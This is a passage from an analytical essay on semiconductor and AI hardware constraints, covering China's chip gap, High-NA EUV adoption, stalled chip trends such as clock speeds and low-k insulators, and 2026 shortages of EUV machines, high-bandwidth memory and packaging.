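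SMIC's 7 nm chips appeared in a Huawei phone in 2023, five years after TSMC's appeared in an iPhone. In late 2025 the analysis firm TechInsights found a denser SMIC process in another Huawei phone, but it was still less dense than the 5 nm process TSMC introduced in 2020. China is therefore at least five years behind in chip manufacturing. Multiple patterning worked well when every chipmaker had to use it, but it has not let China keep pace with companies that have EUV.

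The gap in AI models is far smaller. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts it at up to nine months in the near future. China is five years behind in chips but less than a year behind in models, which looks like strong evidence that better algorithms can make up for missing hardware.

However, Chinese laboratories have not been limited to Chinese chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China, which is about 900,000 processors at the power use of Nvidia's 72-processor racks. In July a White House official accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model with banned Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *White House*), although Nvidia's chief executive disagreed. Chinese companies have also rented Nvidia chips in data centres abroad.

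Chinese developers have also had help from American models. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a more capable one and gets some of the benefit of the other developer's compute. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents and found increasingly sophisticated uses of the technique, according to AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). So the small gap partly reflects chips and training that depended on EUV.

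Both sources of help are now shrinking. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for data centres abroad that supply large amounts of computing power from advanced US chips to Chinese companies. American developers have also become better at blocking distillation. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say that Moonshot's major releases usually come six months apart, and that the company expects the gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power.

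If each release brings the same improvement as before, Moonshot would be progressing at half its former speed or less. Under the formula for a cut in compute, with the exponents from the tenfold example, progress halves when a laboratory loses about 60% of its compute. The forecast is therefore plausible for a company that would keep some chips at home. It is a forecast of slower progress rather than a halt, and it comes from people whose names and motives readers can't check.

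Moonshot's rival Z.ai has already delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters that it had planned to release in November. One source blames the delay partly on the new obstacles to distillation, and says the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Meanwhile, Z.ai has released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets it match models three or four times as large. If that is right, it's a good example of a laboratory using better algorithms to cope with a shortage, although the larger model is still delayed.

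A long enough shortage could also create new suppliers. Experts told AFP that the curbs limit China's access to chips for now but give Beijing more reason to develop its own (*US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, 2026). The next year or two should be a cleaner test than the last seven years if the rule works and smuggling falls.

### High-NA EUV

The next lithography machine, High-NA EUV, is already behind its original schedule. It uses the same light as ordinary EUV but has a larger numerical aperture, 0.55 instead of 0.33, so it can print 8 nm features in one exposure instead of 13 nm. Fomenkov said in his 2019 slides that chipmakers would need it for the 3 nm generation, but Samsung and TSMC both began making 3 nm chips in 2022 without it. ASML then expected High-NA to enter volume production in 2025.

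In July 2026, Intel became the first company to use high-NA EUV machines for a high-volume logic product, making some of its Panther Lake laptop processors with them. According to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026), Intel uses the machines for only certain layers, which it can also print on ordinary EUV machines. The high-NA machines were available for use 84% of the time in July, and ASML wants 90% by the end of the year, according to van Gerven's *ASML expects high-NA EUV to reach production-grade availability by year-end* (2026).

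| Company | First planned or actual volume use of High-NA |
|---|---|
| Intel | selected layers in 2026, then its 14A process in 2027–2028 |
| Samsung | memory chips by 2028 |
| SK Hynix | memory chips in 2028 |
| TSMC | processors from 2030 |

TSMC matters most for AI because it makes Nvidia's processors. In 2025 it said that its A14 process, due in 2028, would need about as many steps as before even without High-NA, as van Gerven (2025) reports in *TSMC skips high-NA for A14*. In April 2026 a TSMC executive called the machines "very, very expensive", according to The Edge Singapore. They cost up to $400 million each. Samsung has also been cautious about High-NA in its processor business. It worries less about faulty chips than about the price of the machines, because it needs to make that business profitable again, according to Chen (2026), in *Samsung keeps High-NA EUV rollout cautious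 as foundry profitability remains the focus*.

High-NA is late for a different reason than EUV was. The machine mostly works, but its largest customer prefers to wait. This fits Adner and Kapoor's slowest regime, in which the old technology can still improve and the new one lacks a complement.

High-NA EUV still lacks a complementary technology, a larger mask. An ordinary EUV exposure covers 26 by 33 mm, or 858 square millimetres. With today's masks, High-NA covers half of that, 429 square millimetres, which is too small for an Nvidia H100, at 814 square millimetres. A chipmaker would have to print such a processor in two halves and join the patterns precisely, or divide it into smaller chips. TSMC and ASML have started a project to double the length of the mask, and ASML plans a pilot line by 2031 and production by 2033 (ASML, 2026). 박 and 황 report that ASML thinks the larger masks could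 make the machines up to 40% more productive.

TSMC's decision means that AI chips will be made with ordinary EUV for at least three more years, with extra exposures where a single one can't print fine enough detail. Each extra exposure takes up time on an EUV machine, which matters more when processor and memory makers are both short of machines than it did when factories had some to spare.

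## Wires, clock speeds and memory: where chip trends did stop

Transistor counts kept rising while EUV was late, but several other chip trends stopped or nearly stopped. Processor clock speeds levelled off around 2005. Engineers never found the insulating materials they had planned to put between a chip's wires. Larger wafers never reached production, and the fast memory inside processors has almost stopped shrinking. These cases are the best evidence that hardware can plateau. Total computing power still grew, but in ways that help some kinds of work much more than others.

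### Why thinner wires are slower

Transistors send signals to one another through metal wires. To send a signal, a transistor has to charge the wire to a new voltage. This takes longer if the wire has a high resistance (R), which limits the current, or a high capacitance (C), which is the charge it needs per volt. The delay is proportional to R × C. If neighbouring wires account for most of the capacitance, then

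R = ρ × length / (width × height)

C ≈ constant × k × length × height / spacing

Here ρ is the resistivity of the metal. The dielectric constant k is a property of the insulator between the wires, and a lower value means less capacitance. It is 1 for a vacuum and about 4 for silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator.

A copper wire 1 mm long, 100 nm wide and 200 nm high has a resistance of about 850 ohms. If its capacitance is 0.2 picofarads, a signal takes about 0.4 × R × C, or 68 picoseconds (trillionths of a second), to reach the other end. Halving the width, the height and the gap to the next wire quadruples the resistance. The capacitance stays the same because the wires' facing sides are half as tall and half as far apart. The delay therefore rises to 272 picoseconds, which is most of a 333-picosecond clock cycle at 3 GHz.

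If the wire also becomes half as long, its resistance only doubles and its capacitance halves, so the delay doesn't change. Shrinking a chip's features therefore mainly slows the long wires that cross it. *Interconnects, an Overview and Critical Review* (Monnig, 2003) showed delays improving on local wires and worsening on these long, or global, wires. Engineers can break up a long wire with amplifiers called repeaters. Delay grows with the square of length, so cutting a wire into four equal pieces reduces the delay from the wire itself to a quarter, but the repeaters add some delay and use space and power.

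Very thin wires have even higher resistance than the formula suggests, because their resistivity rises. An electron in copper travels about 39 nm on average between collisions, according to *First-principles high-throughput screening of ruthenium compounds for advanced interconnects* (2026). In a narrower wire, it hits the sides more often. *Advanced Interconnects* (Baklanov, Adelmann and colleagues, 2014) reports a drastic rise in resistivity below 20 nm. Copper also needs a barrier layer to keep it from leaking into the insulator. With a 3 nm barrier on each side, a 20 nm trench has room for only 14 nm of copper.

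Copper was itself a remedy for slow wires. IBM made the first working processor with copper wires in 1997, and copper's resistivity is about 40% lower than that of aluminium, the metal it replaced. But each new chip generation usually reduces a wire's width and height by 30%, which doubles its resistance per millimetre, so the switch to copper didn't quite make up for one generation of shrinking.

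Ruthenium could be the next metal used for chip wires. Its electrons travel only about 7 nm between collisions, so its resistance rises less as wires get thinner, and it doesn't need the thick barrier that copper does. *Role of surface states and band modulations in ultrathin ruthenium interconnects* (2026) still describes it as a candidate, nearly three decades after the move to copper.

### The insulators that kept slipping

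A better insulator would also make wires faster, because lowering its dielectric constant (k) from 4 to 2 halves the capacitance and therefore the delay. The industry's 1994 roadmap scheduled k to fall from 4.0 in 1995 to 2.3 in 2001 and below 2 in 2004 (Ho, 2002). Later editions moved the dates back, which Monnig called "roadmap creep".

| Edition of the roadmap | k of about 2.5 expected | k of about 2.0 expected |
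|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 2000 | about 2003 |
| 1998 | 2000 or later | about 2002 |
| 1999 | early 2004 | 2006 |
| 2000 | about 2007 | 2006 or later |
| 2001 | early 2006 | about 2012 |

Over four years, the planners postponed the target date for a k of 2.5 by about six years and the date for 2.0 by about nine. In 2003 they postponed the targets by roughly another three years, according to JEITA, the Japanese electronics industry association. Baklanov and colleagues note that recent editions still gave 2012 as the date for a k of 2.5.

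Air has a k of about 1, so filling the insulator with tiny pores lowers its average k. Monnig estimated that pores become necessary at a k of about 2.5. But porous materials are soft, stick poorly to metal, and crack or get damaged during the later steps of chipmaking. The supporting layers around them also have a higher k, which raises the effective value. By Monnig's figures, a material with a k of 2.2 gives an effective value of 2.57, and even air gives 1.5.

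In October 2004 about 140 specialists met at a conference sponsored by Sematech. *Alternative Strategies May Supplant Low-k Materials Development for Future ICs* (2004) reports that speakers appeared to agree with Sematech that effective k values below 2.5 might cost too much for many designs. The planners of the international roadmap took longer to give up on better insulating materials, but in ITRS's *Interconnect Summary* (2013) they wrote that insulators had reached "the end of materials solutions". They now hoped for further gains from air gaps between the wires, a technique that makers of flash memory had begun to use.

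Of the cases here, this is the closest to a complement that arrives late. The industry had scheduled the use of a material, then waited about 15 years for it, and it mostly never came. Chipmakers could still add transistors in the meantime, using copper, repeaters and extra layers of wiring, and accepting slower signals across the chip.

### Why voltage stopped falling

Wires were only part of the reason clock speeds stalled. Heat was the more immediate limit. The power a transistor uses in switching is proportional to

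C × V² × f

where V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. For decades, engineers reduced the voltage along with the size of the transistors. The table shows why this mattered, for a step in which every dimension shrinks by 30% and the clock speeds up to match.

| Change in one generation | Voltage also falls 30% | Voltage stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Capacitance per transistor | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
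| Voltage squared | × 0.49 | × 1 |
| Clock frequency | × 1.43 | × 1.43 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.49 | × 1 |
| Transistors per square millimetre | × 2.04 | × 2.04 |
| Heat per square millimetre | × 1 | × 2.04 |

Falling voltage let chips become faster and denser without getting hotter. If the voltage stays fixed, the heat from each square millimetre doubles every generation, and it grows by 43% even if clock speed stays the same.

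The voltage stopped falling because transistors leak. A transistor switches on when its input passes a threshold voltage, and it needs a lower threshold to stay fast at a lower supply voltage. But each 0.1-volt cut in the threshold increases the current leaking through a switched-off transistor at least tenfold. This effect comes from the way heat spreads the energies of electrons, so better manufacturing can't remove it. Supply voltages fell from 5 volts around 1990 to a little over 1 volt by about 2005, and have fallen only slightly since.

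In ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2001), industry planners warned that leakage in low-power chips was rising tenfold per generation, and that fast processors were on course to exceed the power limits of their packages 25-fold within 15 years. Yet they also projected that clock speeds would rise from 1.7 GHz in 2001 to 5.2 GHz in 2005, 11.5 GHz in 2010 and 28.8 GHz in 2016. A cycle at 28.8 GHz lasts 35 picoseconds, about half the time a signal needs to cross 1 mm of the thicker wire in the example above.

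Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 GHz in 2004. Twenty years later, the company's fastest desktop processor could reach 6.2 GHz for short periods, an average gain of about 2.5% a year. In the 2001 table, the planners forecast that clock speeds would rise by 38% in the first year and by an average of 21% a year over the full 15 years. By 2013 they had cut their forecast to 4% a year.

### Many slower processors instead of one fast one

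Chipmakers still had more transistors to use each year, so they put several processors, or cores, on one chip. A core running at 80% of its usual clock speed and voltage uses 0.8 × 0.8², or 51%, of its usual power. Two such cores use about as much power as one at full speed and do 60% more work, if the work can be divided between them. If it can't, the program takes 25% longer than it would on one core at full speed.

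Graphics chips go much further in the same direction. They were designed to do the same simple calculation for millions of pixels, so they have thousands of small arithmetic units that share control circuits, which saves a great deal of energy. According to one widely used set of figures, a 16-bit multiplication takes about 1.1 picojoules, but a fast general-purpose processor uses 20 to 40 picojoules to manage each instruction. If one instruction starts hundreds of multiplications, managing it adds little to the energy used for each one.

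Neural networks suit this hardware because they consist mostly of large matrix multiplications, and the processor can calculate each number in the result separately. In 2012 researchers in Toronto used two Nvidia gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition system that set off the deep-learning boom. Today's AI chips descend from those cards or from specialised designs, such as Google's TPUs, that also do many calculations in parallel. Nvidia's H100 runs at less than 2 GHz, about half the clock speed of the 2004 Pentium.

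One of the most important trends in computing stopped for good, and AI hardware still improved enormously. This supports the workaround view and fits Veedrac's finding that the solution that arrives is usually ordinary. Graphics chips were already on sale for playing games, so nobody had to invent a new material or a new kind of transistor first.

But adding processors didn't make up for the end of clock growth in every program. If 5% of a program's work must be done one step at a time, no number of processors can make it more than 20 times as fast. For people who depended on such programs, computing speed has been close to flat for 20 years. Anyone forecasting in 2001 would have had to predict both that clock speeds would stop rising and which kinds of software would keep getting faster anyway.

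AI has sequential steps too. A language model normally generates one word at a time, and a training run finishes one update to the model before starting the next. With more chips, a developer can run 10,000 agents at once, as OpenAI did on the Navier–Stokes problem, but can't make one agent think 10,000 times as fast. If future progress depended on very long chains of reasoning rather than many parallel attempts, the old limit on speed would matter again.

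The gains from specialisation also run out. Once nearly all of a chip's energy goes into arithmetic, little overhead is left to remove, and designers again depend on better transistors, numbers with fewer bits or faster memory.

### Memory that stopped shrinking

Each cell of SRAM, the fast memory inside a processor, normally has six transistors, which must match closely for the cell to hold its value reliably. In TSMC's N3E process, SRAM cells stayed the same size as at 5 nm while the rest of the chip shrank. Memory took up 44% of the area of Google's second-generation TPU. If everything else on such a chip shrank by half and the memory stayed the same size, the chip would still be 72% of its original size.

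DRAM progress has slowed over a longer period. A DRAM cell stores a bit as charge on a capacitor. The 2001 planners noted that its capacitance had to stay at least 25 to 35 femtofarads, however small the cell became. Manufacturers therefore had to use new insulators or fit more capacitor surface into less area.

The number of bits on a DRAM chip historically doubled every 18 months. In 2001, ITRS lengthened the expected doubling time to two years, and to as much as three in later years. *2009 ITRS ORTC Technology Trends* (Allan, 2010) reports another one-year delay and a doubling time of three years. DRAM density now takes about a decade to double.

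High-bandwidth memory, which stacks DRAM chips, has greatly increased memory bandwidth, but arithmetic speed has grown faster. From Google's second TPU to its seventh, peak speed rose 50-fold, from 46 trillion to 2,300 trillion operations a second, while memory bandwidth rose 12-fold. To keep the newer chip busy, software has to use each number it fetches about four times as often. Stacking also doesn't shorten the wait for any single piece of data.

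Flash memory, which stores files in phones and data centres, fared better because its makers stopped relying on ever finer printing and began building cells in layers. *Lithography & Patterning* (2023), from IRDS, the successor to the ITRS roadmap, describes flash as still improving with relatively large features and no need for sharper lithography. A delay in new lithography machines would therefore hardly affect it.

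Processors may eventually follow flash memory in replacing shrinking with stacking, since IRDS projects a long-term switch to stacked transistors. But stacking may be harder for processors because it adds more critical layers, and each is another chance for a fault. IRDS estimates that the defect rate per EUV exposure would have to fall roughly tenfold every generation, many times faster than it does now.

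### The wafers that never grew

Chipmakers began moving from 200 mm to 300 mm silicon wafers in about 2001. The next size was to be 450 mm, with 2.25 times the area and more than twice as many chips per wafer. The 2001 roadmap put high-volume production at about 2013. Allan puts pilot lines in 2012 and production between 2014 and 2016. ITRS's *Executive Summary* (2011) narrows the production date to 2015 or 2016 and reports that Intel, Samsung, TSMC, IBM and GlobalFoundries would invest $4.4 billion. By 2011 the industry had agreed on standards for the containers and loading equipment.

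Production on the larger wafers never began, and the industry still uses 300 mm ones. Its planners had wanted the larger size to cut manufacturing costs by 30% and halve the time a wafer spends in the factory, so chips became more expensive than they might have been. But this didn't limit what a chip could do, and companies could still expand production by building more 300 mm factories.

Larger wafers would be more useful now that AI companies want more chips than factories can make. They would help most in steps that treat a whole wafer at once, such as etching, and less in lithography, where the machine prints one small area at a time, so a larger wafer takes longer.

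The episode also shows that money and agreement among the largest buyers aren't always enough to bring a technology into production. The five companies included the three that invested in ASML and helped to do this for EUV, which made finer chips possible. Moving to 450 mm wafers would only have made chips cheaper.

### How far to trust a roadmap

The roadmap was sometimes too pessimistic. Chipmakers introduced new processes every three years in the 1980s, and the 1994 roadmap assumed the same pace. According to ITRS's *IRC Overview* (2013), processor makers sped up to a two-year cycle in the 1990s, and memory makers soon followed. Under the 1994 roadmap, the three steps from 350 nm to 130 nm features would have lasted from 1995 to 2004, but the industry finished them in 2001.

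| Target | Edition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 130 nm features in 2004 | 1994 | reached in 2001 |
| 500 MHz clock in 2001 | 1994 | about 1.7 GHz in 2001 |
| Insulator k below 2 in 2004 | 1994 | 2.5 still a target for 2012 |
| 45 nm half-pitch in 2010 | 2001 | still on schedule in the 2009 edition |
| 11.5 GHz clock in 2010 | 2001 | 3 to 4 GHz in most fast processors |
| 450 mm wafers in about 2013 | 2001 | never in production |

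The errors go in both directions, even for the same quantity. The 1994 roadmap's clock speed forecast for 2001 was more than three times too low, and the 2001 roadmap's forecast for 2010 was about three times too high. Both editions extended a trend just before it changed, so a forecaster can't correct a roadmap by adding a fixed number of years to every date.

The planners intended the roadmap to be more than a forecast. The 2001 edition describes it as a challenge, a list of what the industry would need to stay on Moore's law. The planners deliberately set ambitious overall targets to offset the caution of the specialist groups. Kahng (2002), in slides on the 2001 edition, lists "requirement" versus "prediction" among the project's tensions. More than 800 people contributed to the roadmap. Suppliers used its dates to decide when to have their own machines and materials ready, so a date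 could prove correct partly because the industry had planned around it.

Shared dates help only if suppliers have something workable to build. They helped hundreds of companies improve lenses, masks and resists in step, but they could not make porous glass strong or stop transistors from leaking. They may even have kept money going to hopeless projects. An unsigned comment published with Semiconductor Digest's article on the 2013 edition calls the insulator targets fantasies that probably wasted over a billion dollars. The commenter, apparently a former developer of such materials, doesn't explain that figure, but the repeated postponements support the complaint about the targets.

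The roadmap's planners coloured a target red if nobody knew how to manufacture it, and warned that treating such numbers as certain would be "a serious mistake". Progress sometimes continued despite red targets. In 1999 the planners saw a barrier of red targets at 100 nm that might stop further shrinking by 2005, and in 2001 they thought the industry could reach it as early as 2003, but chipmakers kept shrinking their chips past that point. The scaling of wiring did slow later, as Edwards (2014) noted from the 2013 tables in *Latest ITRS underlines slowdown in interconnect and IC scaling*.

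Comparing successive editions is more informative than reading one. If a target's date slips by a year or more for every year that passes, as it did for the insulators between 1997 and 2001, the technology isn't getting any closer. The date for the 8 nm half-pitch has slipped that fast too, from 2028 in the 2021 schedule to 2033 in the current one. But a date can also slip because customers have found something easier, and readers can't tell that from a plateau by looking at the dates alone.

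## What AI hardware is waiting for now

Most of what AI developers lack in late 2026 is technology that already works but is in short supply. Manufacturers can't produce enough EUV machines, memory stacks and gas turbines. In the past, computing was mostly held up by immature technologies. In 2006, for example, chipmakers couldn't buy a strong EUV light source because nobody knew how to make one. A production shortage is easier to forecast than the solution to a technical problem, because factories have construction schedules, but it can still last for years.

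Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. To keep up the current pace, the industry has to produce 2.5 times as much of every input each year, use less of it per unit of computing, or take it from other buyers.

### EUV machines

ASML can build about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026. In July, it planned to raise that by 30% for 2027, to about 85, and was studying another 30% increase for 2028, to about 110 (ASML, 2026). Customers had already booked nearly all of the output through 2027, according to *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* (Sterling and Vifflin, 2026). By October, customers had raised their forecasts again. ASML expected to fall short of demand in 2027 and 2028 and was looking for ways to exceed the 2028 figure, according to *ASML expects demand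 to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (Evertiq, 2026). Some customers were already asking about orders for 2029 and 2030.

The number of machines in use grows even more slowly than yearly production does. Chipmakers had about 300 EUV machines in March 2026, according to Kandek (2026). If they also had that many at the start of the year, they would have about 365 by the end of 2026, 450 a year later and 560 at the end of 2028, growing 22–24% a year. For AI computing power to grow 2.5-fold a year, each machine's contribution would have to double every year.

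Machines already installed can make up some of the difference. ASML sells upgrades that let them expose more wafers, and its service and upgrade sales reached €3.3 billion in the third quarter.

A larger source is wafers that now go into other products. The main AI chip designers took only about 12% of advanced processor wafers in 2025. They can get more without waiting for a new factory by outbidding the makers of phones, PCs and networking equipment.

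Chip designs also improve. Each GB200 processor in Nvidia's 72-processor rack does about 5 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second, compared with 2 quadrillion for the H100. But it contains two pieces of silicon, each about as large as an H100, so performance per wafer rose only about 25% over two years, or about 12% a year. In *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute* (2026), Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects the next generation, Rubin, to triple performance. Rubin also has two large pieces of silicon, so performance per wafer would rise about 70% a year. The gain per EUV machine would be smaller, because Rubin's 3 nm wafers need more EUV exposures.

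The table shows what share of advanced wafers AI chips would need if their computing power grew 2.5-fold a year and the wafer supply grew 23% a year, in line with the number of EUV machines. The share starts at 12% in 2025.

| Yearly gain in computing power per wafer | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 50% | over 100% | – | – |
| 1.3-fold | 19% | 29% | 46% | 72% | over 100% |
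| 1.6-fold | 15% | 19% | 25% | 31% | 40% |

In the middle row, AI chip production could keep growing at its present rate until 2029. Phones, PCs and other products would then get about a quarter fewer wafers than in 2025, and none a year later. In the bottom row, EUV machines would not be a bottleneck this decade.

Epoch AI counts computing power in 8-bit operations, so the 2.5-fold figure leaves out the gain from switching to lower-precision 4-bit numbers, which doubles the speed of a GB200. The switch takes time, since past number formats took three to four years to spread, according to Epoch AI.

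### Patel's argument that EUV becomes the limit

Patel argues that ASML will be the main constraint on AI computing by 2030. According to Patel's figures, as relayed by Kandek, the chips for one gigawatt of Rubin systems take about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 of 5 nm logic and 170,000 of DRAM. Those wafers need about 2 million EUV exposures, which would keep 3.5 of ASML's EUV machines busy for a year. Patel expected ASML's output to rise from about 70 of these machines a year to a little over 100 by 2030. All the machines in use by then could make chips for about 200 gigawatts a year, if they made nothing else.

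Two million exposures a year on 3.5 machines is about 65 an hour per machine, running around the clock. ASML demonstrated 125 wafers an hour in 2017, so the estimate leaves plenty of time for maintenance and for resists that need a higher dose. Upgrades could raise the maximum rate further.

Patel's limit of 200 gigawatts a year is also far above present output. He expects the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. Since 2022, 72% of AI computing power has gone there, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, so the world might be adding about 28 gigawatts a year, a seventh of the limit. But if computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, the amount added in 2030 will be 39 times the amount added in 2026. To stay within 200 gigawatts, each watt would then have to provide more than five times as much computing power as in 2026. At the pace of efficiency gains that Veedrac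 estimated, it would provide only about 3.3 times as much. On these figures, the industry would reach Patel's limit in 2029 or 2030.

Analysts thought ASML's July announcement had eased the problem. ASML planned to build 110 machines in 2028, more than Patel had expected for 2030. It could manage both increases without new cleanrooms, according to *ASML signals pricing power and a two-year capacity sprint* (Hsiao, 2026). ASML's October warning weakens this argument, because customers' plans had grown faster than ASML's own. Further expansion would probably need new buildings and more mirrors from Zeiss.

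Chipmakers could also use older factories. Nvidia's A100, made without EUV, does about a third as many 8-bit operations a second as the H100 on a similar area of silicon. A developer using such chips would need about three times as many, each with its own packaging and memory stacks. This substitute would work only if EUV machines were scarce and memory was plentiful, but in 2026 the shortage is of memory rather than EUV machines.

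### Memory

A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The processors have to read the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from memory to produce each token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives an example based on Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model with a trillion weights. At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes. A rack of 72 GB200 processors can read 576 terabytes a second, so reading all the weights once takes it 0.87 milliseconds. The rack therefore can't read them more than about 1,150 times a second, however fast its arithmetic is.

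Serving many users at once helps, because reading the weights once can produce a token for each of them. But the system also stores intermediate results for each user's text, known as the KV cache, which users can't share. The cache takes up about 0.28 gigabytes for a text of 8,500 tokens and would take up about 4.2 gigabytes for 128,000 tokens. With 120 users at the longer length, the rack would spend as much time reading caches as reading weights.

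This is a particular problem for AI agents, which often work with long documents or large amounts of code. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 the world's GB200 and GB300 processors, running a model like Kimi K2.6, could have produced 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token prompts but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts.

Slow memory can limit how capable models become, as well as how quickly they serve customers, because in reinforcement learning a model has to generate its practice attempts token by token.

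So far, chip designers have kept up by fitting more memory to each processor. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, about twice as much as the H200. Epoch AI estimated in May that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips has grown 4.1-fold a year, compared with 3.4-fold for computing power. In November, Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* found that the capacity to run agents had grown much faster than computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. But demand for tokens appears to be growing about tenfold a year.

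High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is in short supply, and Epoch AI expects the shortage to last through 2027. IntuitionLabs' *HBM, DRAM & AI Demand* (2026) reports that all three makers (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) have effectively committed their 2026 output. Micron estimates that HBM sales rose from $18 billion in 2024 to about $35 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. HBM now accounts for about two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components.

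Memory makers can convert ordinary DRAM production to HBM, but they lose a lot of output. To make HBM, they have to etch holes through each chip, fill them with metal, grind the wafer thin and stack the chips. A fault in one layer can ruin the stack. If each layer had a 99% chance of working, a stack of 12 would work 89% of the time. According to upcurious in *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*, a gigabyte of HBM takes up about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and the ratio is rising towards four.

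AI's demand for memory is already raising prices for other buyers. The price of one type of DDR5 memory for PCs rose from $110 to $415 between May and December 2025, according to a blog post by Alderson. Upcurious expects AI to use about 20% of the world's DRAM wafers in 2026. If that amount doubled every year and total supply stayed flat, AI would use 40% in 2027 and 80% in 2028. At that rate, AI companies could take memory from other products for about two more years before depending almost entirely on new factories.

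Memory makers have run out of cleanroom space for more machines, and SK Hynix's new plants in South Korea and Indiana are mostly due to open or reach volume production in 2028 and 2029. Ken Huang, who writes a newsletter on AI agents, doubts that the shortage will ease for most business customers before late 2027 or 2028, and thinks the fastest high-bandwidth memory could stay scarce into 2030. The earlier dates are more reliable because they depend on buildings that companies have already planned, while the 2030 date is a guess about demand.

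In the meantime, software can somewhat reduce how much data has to be read for each token. Kimi K2.6 stores its cache in compressed form, which takes extra arithmetic but less reading. In speculative decoding, a small model guesses the next several tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass, so correct guesses yield several tokens from one reading of the weights. Epoch AI estimates that this raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2. The gain is useful but smaller than a year's growth in demand, and large providers probably use the technique already.

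Memory is the most likely bottleneck before 2029. The main problem is a shortage of capacity, although manufacturers also have to bring a new generation, HBM4, into volume production at the same time. TechSoda's *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3* reports that Nvidia approved three suppliers of HBM4 in June 2026, so a technical problem at one company is less likely to stop production of Nvidia's next chips, called Rubin. But early estimates give SK Hynix about 60–70% of the HBM4 orders for Rubin, so a problem there would still be serious.

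### Packaging

Packaging was the previous bottleneck. TSMC's method, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), uses a silicon interposer with dense wiring because ordinary packages can't fit enough connections between a processor and its memory. In late 2024 and early 2025, the four main AI chip designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity.

| End of year | CoWoS capacity, wafers a month |
|---|---|
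| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |

TSMC does not publish these figures, so Epoch AI took them from industry analysts. The figures imply that capacity rose almost fivefold in two years. By the end of 2025 the four designers were using 80–85% of it. TechSoda reports that by mid-2026 HBM had replaced packaging as the main constraint.

This is an encouraging precedent for other shortages of mature technology. TSMC already knew how to do the work, and it could expand without waiting for EUV machines because an interposer's wiring is much coarser than a processor's. Customers also had some alternatives, including Intel's EMIB, which connects chips with small silicon bridges instead of one large interposer. Memory makers can't expand as quickly because they need new buildings and lithography machines.

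When packaging became easier to get, chip shipments rose only until memory ran short, as the minimum rule implies. Forecasters who consider one shortage at a time will therefore tend to expect relief too early.

### Links between chips

A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips. Some chips hold different layers, while others divide up the multiplications within a layer. Several copies of the model also process different text at once, and they have to combine their corrections before the next step begins.

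When a calculation is split into smaller pieces across more chips, the chips exchange more data per operation. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations and involves 3n² numbers (two inputs and a result), or 2n/3 operations for each number moved. If each chip gets matrices with half as many rows and columns, it does an eighth of the arithmetic but moves a quarter of the data. It therefore needs twice as much bandwidth for each operation, and sits idle if the links between chips can't provide it.

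Processing more text in each step makes the pieces larger again, but beyond a certain amount, extra text adds little because all of it is used to correct the same version of the model. Larger models therefore need more steps, which have to happen in order. If a run of a million steps has to finish in 90 days, each step can take at most 7.8 seconds, including the time for signals to pass through every layer and back.

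In *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (2024), Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph calculated that moving data would make chips significantly less efficient in a three-month training run of more than about 10^28 operations, and would make a run of more than about 10^31 infeasible. At the growth rate of the time, developers would have reached the first limit in about three years. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph found that much larger runs might be possible with more text per step, or with models that have fewer but wider layers.

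Training runs still seem to be well below the first limit. The largest one that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026 was Grok 4's, which used about 5 × 10^26 operations, a twentieth of the limit. Most of the Claude models of 2026 used fewer than 10^26.

Hardware and training methods have also changed since 2024. Servers with H100 chips usually joined eight processors by their fastest links, while Nvidia's current racks join 72, so more traffic can stay on fast connections. In reinforcement learning, separate groups of chips can generate attempts at a task with little communication between them, so this part of training can spread over many machines, or even many sites, more easily than the training Erdil and Schneider-Joseph modelled.

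Chip-to-chip bandwidth grows about 35% a year, according to a Stanford course page that draws on Epoch AI's data. A better processor can therefore need more bandwidth than its links provide, even if neither is in short supply.

Optical links can carry data farther than the copper links inside Nvidia's racks, which carry very fast signals only a metre or two. For longer distances, plug-in modules turn the electrical signal into light, but they use a lot of power. Co-packaged optics would put the converter in the same package as the chip, so the electrical signal would travel only millimetres. Nvidia announced network switches of this kind in 2025, but according to Futurum Group, the industry is still debating whether and when wider use will pay off.

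Co-packaged optics is more like the late technologies of the past than any other hardware AI developers are waiting for. It works in early products, but nobody is sure when it will be reliable and cheap enough for general use. Plug-in modules, which data centres already use in large numbers, are a good substitute. If co-packaged optics arrives five years late, developers will probably pay more for electricity and lose some efficiency on the largest runs, but that delay alone seems unlikely to cause a plateau.

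### Electric power

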